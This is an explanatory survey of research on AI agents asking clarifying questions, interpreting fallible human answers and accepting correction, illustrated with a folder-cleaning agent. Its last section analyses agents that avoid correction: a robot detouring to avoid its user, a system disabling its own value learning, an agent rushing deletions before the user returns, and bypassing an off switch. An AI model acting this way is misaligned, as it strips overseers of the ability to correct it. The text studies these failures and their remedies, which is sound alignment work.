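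Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played the user, who had a particular version in mind, and the same model judged the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain and was otherwise the same. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest allowance for long messages, the results were:

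| | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, first answer final | 5.6 | – | 0.553 |
| Information gain, first answer final | 9.1 | – | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, user can correct | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, user can correct | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when it could rely on corrections. The information-gain version asked nearly as many as before and also received corrections. With the smallest allowance, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2, so the saving depends on the settings.

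Asking questions improved correctness modestly. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it could see the reference answer, and asking five or six questions closed a little under half of that gap. A simpler method sampled 20 responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask. It scored 0.564 when the first answer was final, but it processed more than three times as much text.

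When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had some room to reason, it did better without asking than with any of the methods that involved asking. It listed the actors from four versions of the film, and the judge didn't penalise the extra material. Covering every interpretation is often a good response to a factual question, though it makes more work for the reader. The folder agent can't cover both interpretations, because it must either delete the files or keep them.

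Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning could replace the explicit calculation. They prompted GPT-5.4-mini to alternate between reasoning and acting, and set its reasoning effort at five levels. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information. That seems plausible, but all three models are small, and larger ones might behave differently.

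The simulated user was a fairly good substitute for a person. People who read the recorded conversations agreed with it in 72 of 89 cases about whether the last answer was satisfactory. However, they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, so real users might send fewer corrections. When its first answer was final, REVOIR still had the highest correctness even if the user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess."

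The second test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen with over 230 objects. The assistant has to make a dish such as an omelette for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, nearly matching an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR did this even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way.

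These results are good evidence that REVOIR can recognise useless questions. They are weaker evidence that it avoids wasting the user's time, because the penalty for each question was only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A question was worth asking if it raised expected satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, which can make it miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the folder agent scores 10 for deleting everything if both the drafts and the reports have backups, but −40 if either lacks one. Leaving the folder scores 0. Each backup exists with probability one half, and each question lowers the score by 1. If the user says that the drafts have a backup, there is still an even chance that the reports don't, so the agent leaves the folder. Asking only about the drafts therefore gains nothing, and neither does asking only about the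 reports, so an agent that looks one question ahead asks neither. But if the agent asks about the drafts first, and about the reports only if the first answer is yes, it can delete safely a quarter of the time. This adds 2.5 to its score on average, while the questions subtract 1.5.

### Asking questions people can answer

The methods so far mostly concern whether a question is useful enough to justify asking it. Robotics researchers had earlier found that a question can look ideal and still be useless because the person can't answer it. In active preference learning, a robot shows a person two or more ways of doing a task and asks which is better. It chooses the options so that it will learn as much as possible about the person's reward function from the answer.

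*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move when it picks up plates. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be best. If it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a reliable answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

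This happened because of volume removal, then a popular method, which picks the question that it expects to rule out the most possible reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, on this measure, no question beats showing the person identical options. The robot can't predict which of two identical options the person will choose, and volume removal counts this unpredictability in the question's favour. They recommend information gain, which they write as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

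information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's average uncertainty when answering

The robot favors questions that the person can answer easily but whose answers it can't predict. It scores each question by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from its own. If the two options are identical, the robot and the person each have 1 bit of uncertainty, so the score is 0. If half of all people would certainly choose one option and the other half would certainly choose the other, the robot still has 1 bit of uncertainty but the person has none, so the score is 1 bit.

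We can calculate the person's uncertainty from the noisy human model. Suppose the person has one of two equally likely intents, and a different option is better under each. If the better option is better by 1, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.16 bits. If it is better by 3, they pick it 95% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.7 bits. The larger difference makes the question easier to answer and more than four times as informative.

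In the user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the final behaviour learned from those questions.

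Another advantage of information gain is that it gives a simple rule for when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop when no single question provides enough information to justify the burden of asking it, because under their model a question never provides more information after another question than it would alone. The value of information doesn't have this property, as the two backups showed. The drawback of information gain is that the designer has to express the burden of a question in bits, and a bit about plate speed matters much less than a bit about whether to delete someone's drafts.

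In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot first watches demonstrations, then asks questions to work out the finer details. The folder agent can likewise ask only about what the user's past behaviour leaves unclear.

### Relevant and answerable questions about code

A coding agent usually writes its own questions rather than giving the user two options to choose between, and it can easily ask for something the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this by having a language model remove some details from reports of real software bugs. This cut the share of bugs that a coding agent could fix from 43.8% to 23.7%.

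Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured which missing details mattered most using Shapley values, which average how much one kind of detail adds across different combinations of the others. Error messages and other evidence of the failure mattered about three times as much as a description of the expected behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is only a rough guide. Their table lists error information as the most common gap in reports, although they argue that reports most often leave out the expected behaviour, which matters less.

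They then looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do, such as sharing an error trace or giving a version number. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal workings or the user's opinion on which version would be best. The folder's owner can probably say whether they still need a draft, but may not know which files the program reads when it starts, so the agent should look that up itself.

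Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores: the share of its questions that the report doesn't already answer, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, the share that the user can answer, and the average importance of the details it asks for. The scores are checked in that order, and a set of questions that does badly on an early score gets no credit for the later ones, so the model can't earn credit for answerable questions by asking for things the user has already said.

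| | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well on the 250 test reports, with a difference of three bugs, but CLARITI required less effort from the user. About 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while CLARITI asked nothing.

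Success fell to 32.0% without the importance score and to 24.4% without the answerability score. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. The result shows that such questions are nearly worthless, though asking them is still slightly better than asking nothing. Even after full training, CLARITI asked questions that users could answer only about 37% of the time. That figure may be too low, because a real user can often look something up or run a command that the original report never mentioned.

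### Training a model on when and how to ask

CLARITI's reward is based on the questions themselves. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead reward a model for what the answers achieve. Their training method, CIGAsk, has separate rewards for when the model asks and how it asks.

In one of their examples, a user asks about a company's tax losses, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for more context, the user only repeated the question, and the model then gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure after one reply.

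CIGAsk's reward for how to ask compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

reward = 0.3 × (log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it))

If the reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is about 0.42. If the user only repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. The reward for when to ask depends on whether the original request was ambiguous:

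| | Model asks | Model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

In tests on financial tables, the fully trained model asked a clarifying question for 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. A model trained without the reward for when to ask did so for only 17% of the ambiguous requests. A model trained without the reward for how to ask still did so for 76%, but its later answers were less accurate. The two rewards therefore seem to have different effects, as Li and colleagues intended.

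The 26% is a bigger problem than it sounds, because only about 16% of requests in this data set are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions went to users whose requests were already clear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for customer-service agents that look things up and make changes for a customer. A separate model, the clarifier, watches the agent work and can ask the customer a question when something goes wrong. Its reward is the increase in the probability of the customer's true goal after the customer answers. Deng and colleagues found that the simulated customer had to reveal details only in response to specific questions, because the clarifier could earn a high reward by asking a more forthcoming customer a vague question. In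 tests, the agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier, 14.9% with a small untrained model as the clarifier and 17.8% once that model was trained. Training also reduced the number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3. Training the clarifier instead to write questions that another model rated highly lowered the success rate to 13.2%.

The two teams disagree about which model should measure the information gain. Deng and colleagues use the model they are training, so that the reward reflects what that model has learned from the reply. Li and colleagues use a copy frozen before this stage of training, because otherwise the standard changes as the model does. When they used the changing model instead, accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests. Deng and colleagues' clarifier still improved with a changing standard, so the effect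 may depend on the task, but the frozen copy looks like the safer choice.

### What a question costs the user

These methods differ most in how they treat the user's time.

| Method | What it tries to increase | Cost of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Information about the person's reward function | Any cost the designer chooses, in bits |
| Dong and colleagues | Score on the task | A fixed amount per question |
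| REVOIR | Score on the task | Depends on the length of the question and the answer |
| CLARITI | Share of good questions and their importance | None |
| CIGAsk | Accuracy, and information about the correct answer | 0.3 for asking about a clear request |
| Deng and colleagues | Information about the user's goal | None |

A fixed penalty for each question is simple, but it treats a yes-or-no question the same as a request to check four thousand file names. In REVOIR's question-answering test, the penalty depends on the length of the message. It is zero up to a set number of words, then rises to 1 at twice that length. With an allowance of 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5. However, the allowance applies to each message separately, so the assistant can ask short questions without penalty until it reaches the maximum number of questions, even though many users would find ten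 short questions more annoying than one long one.

CLARITI's reward consists of shares and averages, so five good questions score the same as one. CIGAsk penalizes asking about a clear request but not asking a second or third question about an ambiguous one. In Deng and colleagues' method, the reward for asking nothing is exactly zero, so any question that is even slightly informative increases the clarifier's reward. After training, these models ask fewer questions than some of the alternatives, but a designer can't tell them that a particular user is in a hurry.

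A rough estimate of the cost of asking is often enough. In the first folder, asking when it shouldn't loses the agent only 0.2 points, and in the second the agent should ask unless the cost is above 6.2. Small losses add up, though, and a user who gets a needless question every day may stop reading the questions carefully. If the answers about the second folder were right only 60% of the time, their value would fall to 0.8, and the agent should no longer ask. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost could depend on how many similar questions the person has already seen, which would help account for this loss of attention.

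## Interpreting answers from a person who can be wrong

When the folder agent asked whether to delete the files, a 10% chance of a wrong answer hardly lowered the value of asking. That calculation treated wrong answers as random, but people also make some mistakes consistently. The agent can then ask again, hear the same wrong answer and become more confident in it. To interpret an answer, the agent needs some idea of the kinds of mistakes the person makes.

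### A complete record of everything a person would do

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano poses a simplified version of this difficulty, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. Its task is to find any reasonable account of what the person wants. Because answering a question is something a person does, the table includes the person's reply to every possible question, however it is worded. Even so, Christiano considers the general problem wide open.

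An agent could use the table to imitate the person perfectly, but not to do better than the person. An agent that copied the folder's owner would delete the configuration file, because the owner would. To do better, it has to know that deleting that file was a mistake and that keeping the drafts wasn't, but the table lists both only as things the owner would do. Testing a model's predictions doesn't help, because a model that treats the deletion as a mistake makes the same predictions as one that treats it as a wish. Christiano concludes that the model of human error is the main part of the job, and he doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

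The table does include the owner's dismay on finding that the program won't start. Most people would take that dismay as proof of a mistake, but this assumes that later regret is better evidence of what the owner wants than the earlier choice. The AI has to get that assumption from somewhere other than the table.

Simple models of human error have worked well enough in narrow tasks, where people behave more or less rationally. Christiano expects them to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

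### Three explanations that fit the same user

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI knows the behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

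Suppose the user archives old drafts whenever they get the choice. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for archiving | Reward for deleting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Archives |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Archives |
| Indifferent: archives whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Archives |

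An AI that accepts the rational explanation will archive the drafts. If it accepts the anti-rational one, it will delete them, believing that the user has been failing to do so for years. If it accepts the indifferent one, it has no reason to do anything. Every possible reward function fits the evidence, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

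Asking the user doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. An anti-rational user who wanted the drafts deleted would also say "archive them", because that answer leads to the result they want least.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give him a better hand than hers. She calls. She may want the money and believe she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. These opposite aims lead to the same call. Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would show which aim she has, provided she plays sensibly to achieve it.

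### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three explanations in the table are about as simple as an explanation can be, because their programs are barely longer than that. The rational one, for example, just adds a line to the behaviour program that gives 1 point to whatever the person does.

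A realistic account of the user is probably longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of why people paid what they did would need to include the sizes of these effects, and people disagree about which choices were even irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they label this a conjecture.

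The other argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the realistic account were very simple, its exact reverse would be nearly as simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs.

The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of the user is a single character, but they would have to know the correct account already. Counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem with simplicity either.

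Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The AI can't learn these from observation alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

This makes the theorem less alarming than it first looks. A designer can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent users by assuming that people usually act and answer in their own interest. But that assumption doesn't identify which of an ordinary user's choices are mistakes, and this was Christiano's main concern.

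### Learning the mistakes along with the wants

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn people's biases from their behaviour. Shah described the work to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. The researchers simulated people in small grid worlds. Some overestimated the chance that their actions would succeed, some underestimated it, some didn't plan far ahead, and some put too much weight on immediate rewards. Someone with that last bias might prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, then change their mind on day 30 and take the one.

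A neural network learned a planner and a reward function together from the simulated behaviour. The researchers then planned perfectly for the inferred reward function and measured how much true reward the resulting plans earned. Without further assumptions, the plans earned about zero on average, as plans for a random reward function would be expected to. The learned planner and reward function reproduced the behaviour together, but the reward function was meaningless on its own.

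It helped to start the network off as a nearly perfect planner and then let it adjust to the behaviour. It also helped to give it the true rewards for half the tasks, so that it could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest. Both methods did slightly better than assuming that people are perfectly rational or rational with some noise, but only when every method had to use the same kind of learned planner. That planner introduces errors of its own, so a designer who is content to assume noisy rationality would do better without it. Shah had expected the true rewards to help much more than the good starting point, but on average they helped only a little more.

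The noisy model fails when a person makes the same mistake every time, as Shah explained to Filan. Under the model, either the person had an improbable run of bad luck or they wanted the result. Suppose the user has pressed a button marked "Clear" ten times, believing that it archives files when it deletes them. With β = 1 and a value difference of 1, each press multiplies the odds in favour of deletion by about 2.7, so ten presses multiply them by about 22,000. An agent that initially assigned a 99% probability to the user preferring archiving would now assign more than 99% to the user preferring deletion. The agent could correct this by asking whether the user knew what the button did.

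Even people can find it hard to agree on what counts as a mistake. Shah gave the example of a system that watches someone eat cake and wrongly concludes that they don't care about their health. Filan objected that people can care about their lifespan and still eat cake, and that the system would also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that a system that assumes perfect rationality could explain both by concluding that people want to avoid violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake.

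In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more informative assumption, which they say may avoid the problem with simplicity. The assumption, called resource rationality, is that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A choice the user considered for ten minutes is then better evidence than a hurried click, and mistakes are most likely where a decision is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and found them extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected to explaining biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment, because that assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. Resource rationality doesn't require that assumption and seems a reasonable starting point, although someone still has to estimate how much effort each decision took.

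### What well-chosen tasks can reveal

Some of the ambiguity does not come from the person's mistakes, and an agent that can choose its questions can remove most of it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds. Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, for example because one gives 5 more points than the other everywhere. This is harmless because the agent would act the same way under either. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the agent has seen the person in too few situations to tell two reward functions apart. Amin and Singh show that the agent can eliminate this kind by choosing the right environments in which to observe the person.

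In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an AI that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as points for parking a car, and the person also has a private reward that applies to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. An AI that optimises only the known reward might park the car perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

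If the AI can design the tasks, it can find the private reward by repeated halving. Suppose the user values a draft at somewhere between −1 and 1 points. The AI offers a choice between keeping the draft and giving it up for a known number of points, starting at 0. If the user keeps it, the value is above 0, and the next offer is 0.5. Seven choices are enough to find the value to within 0.01. The known points also provide a unit, so the AI learns how much the user values the draft as well as whether they want it.

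The theorem covers only the number of rounds, which doesn't grow with the number of drafts because each round can include all of them. But the number of decisions grows with the number of drafts, and a user with 4,000 files would have to make 28,000.

Often the AI can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then let it propose a way of doing each task, and the person demonstrates a better way whenever the proposal falls short by more than a set tolerance. The AI keeps track of the reward functions that could still be right and acts on the one at the centre of this set. Each correction cuts the set through the middle. For d features and a tolerance of ε, the number of corrections is at most:

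2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065 in the worst case, for tasks that an opponent could have picked to confuse the AI. If the tasks repeat, the AI can copy what the person showed it last time, even if it never learns why the person acted that way.

Both results assume that the person always demonstrates the best behaviour, and the second also assumes that they notice when the AI falls short. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is hard to accept in the folder example, where the user may not notice that a draft is missing until next year.

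Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human irrationality creates another kind of ambiguity, which watching someone in more tasks won't necessarily remove. Suppose the user values a draft at 0.6 but misreads the first offer and gives it up for 0 points. The agent now searches only below 0. The user keeps the draft in every later round, so the estimate ends up just under 0, about 0.6 too low. An estimate so close to the limit is a warning sign, and an agent that noticed it could repeat the first offer. That would correct a slip, but it wouldn't help if the user misunderstood the offer in the same way again.

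### How wrong a model can be before it matters

Every model of people is wrong somewhere, so a designer needs to know which errors are dangerous. Suppose a dialog box highlights the delete button, which pushes everyone towards deletion as much as an extra 0.2 of value would. At β = 1, a user who prefers archiving by 0.1 will now archive 47.5% of the time instead of 52.5%. An agent that doesn't know about the push will conclude that this user slightly prefers deletion, and more observations will only make it surer. If it then deletes, however, the loss is only 0.1. As long as the agent has everything else right, it mistakes which option someone prefers only when they prefer archiving by less than 0.2, so it never loses more than 0.2 per choice.

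An even smaller error can be much more harmful when the stakes are high. In the second of the two folders, where the agent could only delete the files or leave them, a user who wanted to keep them lost 50 points if the agent deleted them. The noisy model at β = 1 predicts that such a user would essentially never press delete. Suppose everyone presses the wrong key once in a thousand times. An agent that hasn't allowed for this will infer from those deletions that the user loses only ln 999, or about 6.9, points when the files are deleted.

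| | Correct model | Model without wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for deleting | 0 | 8.6 |
| Expected score for leaving the files | 2 | 2 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 8 | 1.4 |

The agent now favors deleting the files, although its model was wrong about only one choice in a thousand. It would still ask first if the penalty for a question were 1 point, but not if it were 2. How often people make a rare choice is therefore a poor guide to how much they would mind the result, so the agent would do better to ask them that directly.

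In Shah's experiments with simulated people, a system that wrongly assumed they were noisily rational did only slightly worse than one that learned their biases. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a wrong model of what people value could lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

### Why a sincere answer can still mislead

A user may answer honestly without understanding the consequences. If the agent asks to delete a configuration file and gives only its name, the user may say yes because they don't recognize the name. Like Alice's call, the answer combines what the user wants with what they believe, and here the belief is wrong. The agent can separate the want from the belief by asking whether the program still needs to work, or by explaining what the file does before asking to delete it.

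Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the broader idea of satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed, and regard it as a partial solution. One practical difficulty is that the agent can't tell the user everything, so it has to judge which facts would change their mind.

The wording of the question can also decide the answer. "Delete 400 files you no longer use?" and "Permanently lose 400 files you made?" may describe the same action. Suppose half of all users want deletion, and 30% of users, whatever they want, give the answer the wording encourages. If the wording encourages deletion, 65% of users will say yes, and only 77% of those will want it. If the agent also asks with the opposite wording, the easily swayed users will contradict themselves, which shows the agent whose answers it shouldn't rely on. Anyone who gives the same answer both times means it, as long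 as the first answer doesn't influence the second. This requires a second question, though, and a more neutral question would often be better than either. Even then, the order of the questions can matter, as it did in survey research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann in which people described their own values.

Some users don't have a settled preference for the agent to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferential gaps, in which a person prefers neither option but doesn't consider them equally good. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom.

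The folder's owner might be similarly torn over the drafts of an abandoned novel. If the owner says "keep" half the time and "delete" half the time, an agent using the noisy model will infer that the options are equally good. It will then delete the novel to save a few megabytes, since any small advantage breaks a tie. But a few megabytes won't usually settle the decision for someone who is torn over a novel. The agent could test for this by mentioning the saving and seeing whether the decision becomes easy. If it doesn't, the agent should leave the novel alone or explain the options and let the owner decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is better when the choice is this hard.

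### Whether there is a fixed answer to find

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think unsettled preferences are a sign of a deeper problem. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values when a choice comes up. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. The weighing depends on the context and may not produce a complete ranking, whereas a reward function always does because it gives every outcome a number. People also change through learning, reflection and deliberate effort, so a reward function that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. If this is right, asking more questions won't necessarily bring the agent closer to a hidden reward function, because there may not be one.

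Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes the objection further by arguing that no fixed specification of values can keep a highly capable, autonomous system aligned, partly because such a system changes the world that the specification describes. For example, designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its decisions, "transparent" has two meanings, and the original training can't settle which one people wanted. Spizzirri includes assistance games in his criticism because they assume that human values take the form of a utility function. He argues that the known remedies undermine each other, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove every possible remedy would fail.

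The best reply is that an agent often needs much less than a complete theory of someone's values, and both papers concede this for limited tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will usually trade one value off against another. Spizzirri says that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside, and he objects to specifications that stop being updated. Clearing a folder is a limited task of this kind. The agent only needs a reward function that is accurate enough for the current task, and it can ask again next time.

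The reply is weaker for an assistant that manages someone's files for ten years. The owner may come to value drafts they once wanted deleted, and a better reading of their old answers wouldn't have revealed this. Such an assistant would have to avoid treating an early answer as permanent, particularly when acting on it couldn't be undone.

### Knowing enough to avoid a disaster

Solving Christiano's problem requires an account of everything a person wants, in enough detail to make better decisions than the person would. Avoiding disasters may require much less. An AI designing a city could avoid a catastrophe without knowing whether its supervisor would prefer something more like New York or more like Jakarta. It would need to understand the mistakes that lead people to approve catastrophic plans, and a short list might cover most of them. For example, people approve plans they haven't understood,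 overlook permanent side effects, and give up control without realising it.

The folder agent could work knowing only that people forget what files are for and underestimate how much they will regret a permanent loss. That is enough reason to keep a backup and to check before deleting anything for good. The agent might still arrange the archive by date when the user would prefer it by project, but that mistake is only an annoyance.

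Regular contact with the supervisor reduces how much the AI has to know in advance. Shah described to Filan how an assistant might plan a city. It would read about urban planning, survey the future residents, and show the supervisor its plan from time to time. If the supervisor objected, the assistant would explain which of their preferences it had been trying to satisfy, and they could tell it if it had guessed wrong. Shah thought that inferring goals by watching people would make up much less than a fifth of this work.

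This seems a convincing answer for disasters that people would recognise if someone described them. It is less convincing for ones that neither the supervisor nor the AI has thought of, because the supervisor would sincerely approve the plan and nothing on the list of human errors would necessarily look unusual. The AI can still notice that part of the plan is permanent, and delay that part or try it on a small scale first. This is easy for a folder, where it can keep a copy of everything, but much harder for a city.

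## Why a system would keep asking and accept correction

An agent defers when it leaves a decision to its supervisor or accepts the supervisor's correction. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what it is trying to maximise. A good model of the supervisor helps the agent interpret answers, but doesn't give it a reason to ask for them or to stop when the supervisor objects.

### A detour to avoid the user

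A simple design based on inverse reinforcement learning finds, at each step, the reward function that best explains the person's behaviour so far, then takes the action that scores best on it. Christiano gives an example of how this can go wrong in a note on Arbital. A robot has to deliver an item from a shop, and is 60% confident that the user wants it at home and 40% confident that they want it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user will say so if they see the robot going the wrong way.

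The robot's best guess is home, so it scores every plan as if home were right. If it avoids the restaurant, it will certainly deliver there, which scores 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that the user will send it to the office, which it scores at 0, so this route scores only 0.6. The robot will therefore take a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4 to avoid hearing from the user. The user would score the route past the restaurant higher, because it always gets the item to the right place.

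The robot could instead maximise a weighted average of the two reward functions, but this narrows the gap without closing it. Home then scores 0.6 and the office 0.4, so the detour scores 0.6 and the restaurant route scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Shah has pointed out that such a system may also gain by disabling its own value learning, because its later actions will then keep serving its current estimate. A folder agent of this kind that currently favours deletion would have reason to finish deleting before its user returns from lunch.

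Christiano suggests two repairs. The first is for the robot to learn what users think of its methods. Most users would object to a robot that avoided them to escape correction, and the robot can learn this like any other preference. The second, which assistance games use, is to give the robot one fixed goal, defined indirectly as whatever the user's reward turns out to be in light of all the evidence, including evidence it hasn't seen yet. The robot then treats where the user wants the item as an unknown fact, like whether the shop is open. It scores the restaurant route at 1 and the detour at 0.6, as the user does. Christiano finds the second repair more attractive in principle, but thinks the first is easier to use when the robot can't calculate a full posterior.

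### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest assistance game in which a robot can refuse correction. The robot has three options. It can bypass the human and act, for example by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

Suppose the folder agent is considering deleting the old reports. There is a 70% chance that the user wants them deleted. Deleting them is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if they don't, so deleting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Switching off leaves the folder alone and is worth 0. If the agent waits and the user never makes a mistake, the user allows only the deletions they want, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless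 human is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and that it is strictly better whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information.

The agent has a reason to wait only if the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the human pressed the off switch at random half the time, the agent would learn nothing about the action from the human's choice. Waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the agent should act immediately.

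Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability p, whichever decision is right:

value of waiting = 0.7 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.3 × p × 20 = 7 − 13p

Waiting is better than acting as long as p is below about 0.46, so the agent should defer even to a user who does only slightly better than a coin toss. But once the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1p. Waiting is then better only if p is below about 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

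A designer might keep the agent artificially unsure of what the human wants so that it keeps accepting correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The agent does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may misunderstand the reply. The assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice and estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the assistant always understands her answer. With these numbers, asking is worse than booking outright if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

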